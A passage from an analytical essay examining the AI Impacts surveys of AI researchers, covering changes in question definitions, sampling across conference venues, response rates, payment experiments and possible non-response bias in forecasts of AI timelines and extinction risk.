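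Grace replies in the methodology post that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to express tiny numbers. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI, and have presumably met other examples of small risks, give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

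These replies work well against the idea that people are rounding up, but less well against the possibility that people have no firm number in mind and take their sense of scale from the question. The point about researchers who have thought more about the subject is also open to doubt since, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about it because it already worries them. Giving the "1 in X" format to a random subset of respondents in a future wave would test the objection directly. Until then, the objection casts more doubt on the level of the estimates than on the comparison between waves, since every wave has used percentages.

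### What the 2019 survey gave up

Zhang and colleagues invited authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 wave but made the definition of HLMI easier to meet. Machines now had to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. For most individual tasks, the researchers made the condition harder so that someone could later check the forecasts. A task now had to be "achieved and made public", whereas the 2016 survey had required only that a leading laboratory could do it within a year.

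The new HLMI question produced a 50% date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers recalculated by the same method. The new definition of HLMI is easier to meet, which should make the date earlier, so opinion could have shifted towards later dates even though the two results are similar.

The task results are more informative, because the new condition could only make dates later, yet 13 of the 18 repeated tasks moved earlier. The date for the bestselling novel, for example, went from 2059 to 2034. If the dates had moved later, nobody could have told whether opinion or the definition was responsible. The result conflicts with Grace and colleagues' finding that 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently, by taking the median of the curves' parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

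For people who had taken the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues kept the original definition of HLMI, and even the mistaken 40-year horizon. They wrote to all 352 and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Because the same people answered the same wording both times, this is a cleaner test of changing opinion than any comparison of whole waves. The date by which the panel gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but a real shift towards later dates cannot be ruled out.

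## Who was invited, who answered and what this does to comparisons

Each main wave of ESPAI goes to a new set of people, chosen by the same rule. AI Impacts writes to everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous calendar year and whose email address it can find. The 2019 panel instead followed the same 49 people from one survey to the next.

Anyone can look up a conference programme and apply the publication rule again. A list of experts picked by the organisers might contain better-informed people, but it would depend on the organisers' judgment, so a later team could not be sure of reproducing it.

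Each ESPAI wave describes the field as it is at the time, whereas a panel would lose members and leave out newcomers. The field's membership has changed a great deal since 2016. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences. In 2022, half of the authors at those conferences came to about 4,271, which suggests that the population had grown roughly fivefold. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had spent a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so probably more than half of the 2023 respondents were not yet working in that area when the 2016 wave ran.

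### The three samples

| Wave | Authors invited | Contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All 2015 authors at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| 2023 | All 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |

In 2022, AI Impacts invited only half of the authors because another team was running a survey at the same time, and the two teams divided the authors between them at random. The split made the 2022 results less precise but did not bias them.

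The response rates depend on the denominator. In 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the emails bounced or failed. The published response rate of 15% is out of the 18,459 working addresses. It would be 14% out of all 20,066 addresses and 13% out of all the names. The AI Impacts page on the 2022 wave does not mention bounced emails. If the 2022 total of 4,271 includes bounced emails, and they were as common as in 2023, the 2022 rate would be about 19% when calculated the same way as the published 2023 rate.

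The response rates also depend on who counts as a respondent. The published rates for 2022 and 2023 include anyone who answered at least one question, and they fall between the two waves. Counting only respondents who finished the survey (73% in 2022 and 95% in 2023) gives rates of 13% and 14%, a slight rise.

### Invitations, reminders and payment

In 2023 the team sent an advance notice that invited questions, then the invitation and at least four reminders. Most people had nine days to respond, whereas the 2016 and 2022 waves each stayed open for more than seven weeks. Reminders seem to make a large difference. In the AI Impacts methodology post, Grace says that various versions of the 2022 invitation drew response rates of 8–9% before repeated reminders raised the rate to about 17%.

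AI Impacts kept the topic vague in all three waves so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content. The opening page of the 2022 questionnaire described the topic as "progress in AI", and the 2023 invitation called it "the future of AI progress". However, the later invitations linked to earlier waves, which had received a lot of publicity by then.

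Before the main 2023 mailing, the team tested whether offering payment would raise the response rate. According to AI Impacts, it offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money had "substantially higher response rates", so the team then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. Neither the paper nor the wiki page gives the two rates. With groups of this size, a gap of about three percentage points would have been unlikely to arise by chance.

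Payment in the earlier waves is harder to establish. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues mention "a financial reward" without giving the amount, and the 2022 wiki page does not mention payment. In January 2024, replying to comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace reported trying $100 "last year" and said that "if anything it lowered the response rate". This probably refers to the 2022 wave, since the 2023 documents describe only the $50 offer. Grace was changing several parts of the 2022 invitation at once, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of payment.

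The missing details make the waves harder to compare. Payment gives people with little interest in the subject a reason to take part, so a change in payment could alter the mix of respondents.

### Whether the new venues explain the 2023 shift

AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, and in that wave the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. The shift might have happened because researchers who published at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner than the others did.

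Grace and colleagues checked this by splitting the 2023 answers by venue. The 50% date for HLMI differed by only 0.25 years between the groups, but the date for FAOL differed by 6.3 years. For 35 of the 38 milestones they compared, the difference was less than 0.6 years. The exceptions were FAOL, playing all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

The paper's appendix describes this comparison as one between authors from the old venues and authors from the new ones, but the main text describes it as one between authors from the old venues and the whole sample. The second reading would imply a larger gap between old and new venues. On either reading, surveying only the old venues would have moved the 2023 HLMI date by about three months at most. It would have moved the FAOL date, which fell by 48 years, by about six years at most.

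These estimates have no margins of error, and two random groups of this size could easily differ by a year on HLMI. But even a gap of several years would explain less than half of the thirteen-year fall, so the new venues don't seriously undermine the comparison between 2022 and 2023.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of conferences is still too narrow. It leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. This limits what the survey can show about AI researchers in general, especially on social risks. It does not affect comparisons over time, because no published wave included those conferences.

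### The case that the respondents are unrepresentative

A low response rate distorts results only if the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't answer. The most detailed published argument that their views do differ is a comment by lilly on Grace's 2024 post. The comment suggests that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. lilly adds that leading medical journals generally want response rates above 60%, and that 15% is poor for a survey that pays so well.

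Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined because of their content. Dietterich told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Mitchell does not answer requests for work from strangers and declined for that reason. Mitchell suspects that the survey attracts junior people and those who are "keen to have their voices heard".

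Others could have left the survey as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 people opened it and answered nothing, about 15% of everyone who opened it. Grace notes in the methodology post that they could see only the first three pages without answering, and that extinction first comes up on the third. Most of them probably left for other reasons. But if all 492 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median would have dropped below 5%.

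### Checks on who answered

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited authors overall, which supports Mitchell's guess that respondents skewed junior.

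These imbalances would distort the results only if the groups also disagreed, and on AI risk they mostly did not. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave such an outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% overall. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up about a tenth of each sample.

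Region affects the dates more. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. They made up 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region is known. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share to about 46% and make the HLMI date slightly less than a year earlier.

None of this measures interest in AI risk, which critics suspect influenced who responded. To measure that, Grace and colleagues use questions about how much respondents had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the questionnaire described as meaning a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or a similar loss of human power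 was still 5%, so a small group of highly concerned people cannot alone account for the 5% median.

A table in the paper's appendix that suggests a much closer link between interest and concern is probably wrong. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Across the whole survey, 38% of respondents, or roughly 1,030 people, gave it a chance of 10% or more. If the table were right, the two groups would account for about 1,000 of those people, leaving almost none among the nearly 1,000 other respondents.

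Checking the answers of respondents who had thought little about AI risk helps address overrepresentation of enthusiasts, but it does less to rule out underrepresentation of sceptics. People who find speculation about extinction silly may have thought about it very little. If they decline the survey, the respondents who had thought little about AI risk will look more concerned than that group really is.

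In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did so, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Grace thinks that perhaps 10% of non-respondents could have had such motives, but considers even that unlikely. Twelve answers are too few to estimate the share, since two out of twelve is statistically compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

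### How much bias it would take

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to lilly by asking how large the bias would have to be. Suppose that concerned researchers are r times as likely to respond as others. If s is the share of respondents who are concerned, the true share p is

p = s / (r − (r − 1)s).

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If people with that view were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 18%. Christiano finds a ratio of three implausible for a survey with such a vague invitation, since the largest difference in response rates between demographic groups was a factor of about 1.5. If the ratio were 1.5, the true share would be about 31%.

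This is a good defence of the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk, but a weaker defence of the exact median. Because 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, a ratio of 1.4 would bring the true share below half and the median below 5%. Differences this large have already been measured between demographic groups, although nobody has shown that opinion has an effect of this size.

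Grace also defends the 15% rate by comparing it with other surveys. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the team used it to predict a rate of only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe to be the largest so far. Grace puts that survey's response rate at 4%, and adds that its organisers chose the population themselves in a way that is not transparent and appear to have excluded about 20% of completed surveys.

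Karanam, a member of that team, presents the survey's results as evidence that researchers are not very concerned about existential risk in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. If Grace's figures are right, that survey is more exposed to participation bias than ESPAI and cannot settle how concerned researchers are. But its low response rate does not make ESPAI's 15% adequate, because both surveys lack answers from most of the population.

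### Constant bias and changing bias

Christiano also argues that non-response interferes less with comparisons over time than with the results of a single wave. This is true if the bias stays roughly the same. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond in both waves, the true shares would be about 38% and 29%. The survey's figures would then be about ten points too high in both years, but the fall would be nearly the same, at nine points instead of ten.

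Suppose the ratio was 1.5 in 2022 and 1 in 2023, perhaps because payment attracted people less interested in the subject. The true share would then be 38% in both years, and the whole fall would come from a change in who answered.

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, AI Impacts began offering $50 to everyone, added venues and shortened the time for responding. Far fewer people dropped out, with 559 of 738 respondents answering the question about long-run impact in 2022 and 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. But the mean answers to the two repeated extinction questions hardly moved, and they should also have fallen if many less concerned people had joined.

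The 13-year fall in the HLMI date is harder to explain by changes in who took part. The largest difference between demographic groups that Grace and colleagues report for 2023 is by region. Yet even going from a sample with no one educated in Asia to one educated entirely there would move the date by only 11 years. Participation could account for the whole fall only through some stronger influence that nobody has measured.

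Data on respondents in 2016 and 2023 also suggest a fairly stable bias. In 2016 women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents, and respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than non-respondents, much as in 2023. The share of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023, so there is no sign that publicity attracted a growing proportion of enthusiasts. No comparable check on non-respondents has been published for 2022, the wave with which 2023 is compared.

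Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 in a future wave and measuring the effect. The 2023 pilot already allows a weaker version of this test, which Grace and colleagues do not report. If the paid and unpaid groups gave different answers before the team offered money to everyone, payment changed the mix of opinion as well as the number of responses. Perhaps only a hundred or so people in each group answered in that time, so the test could detect only large differences.
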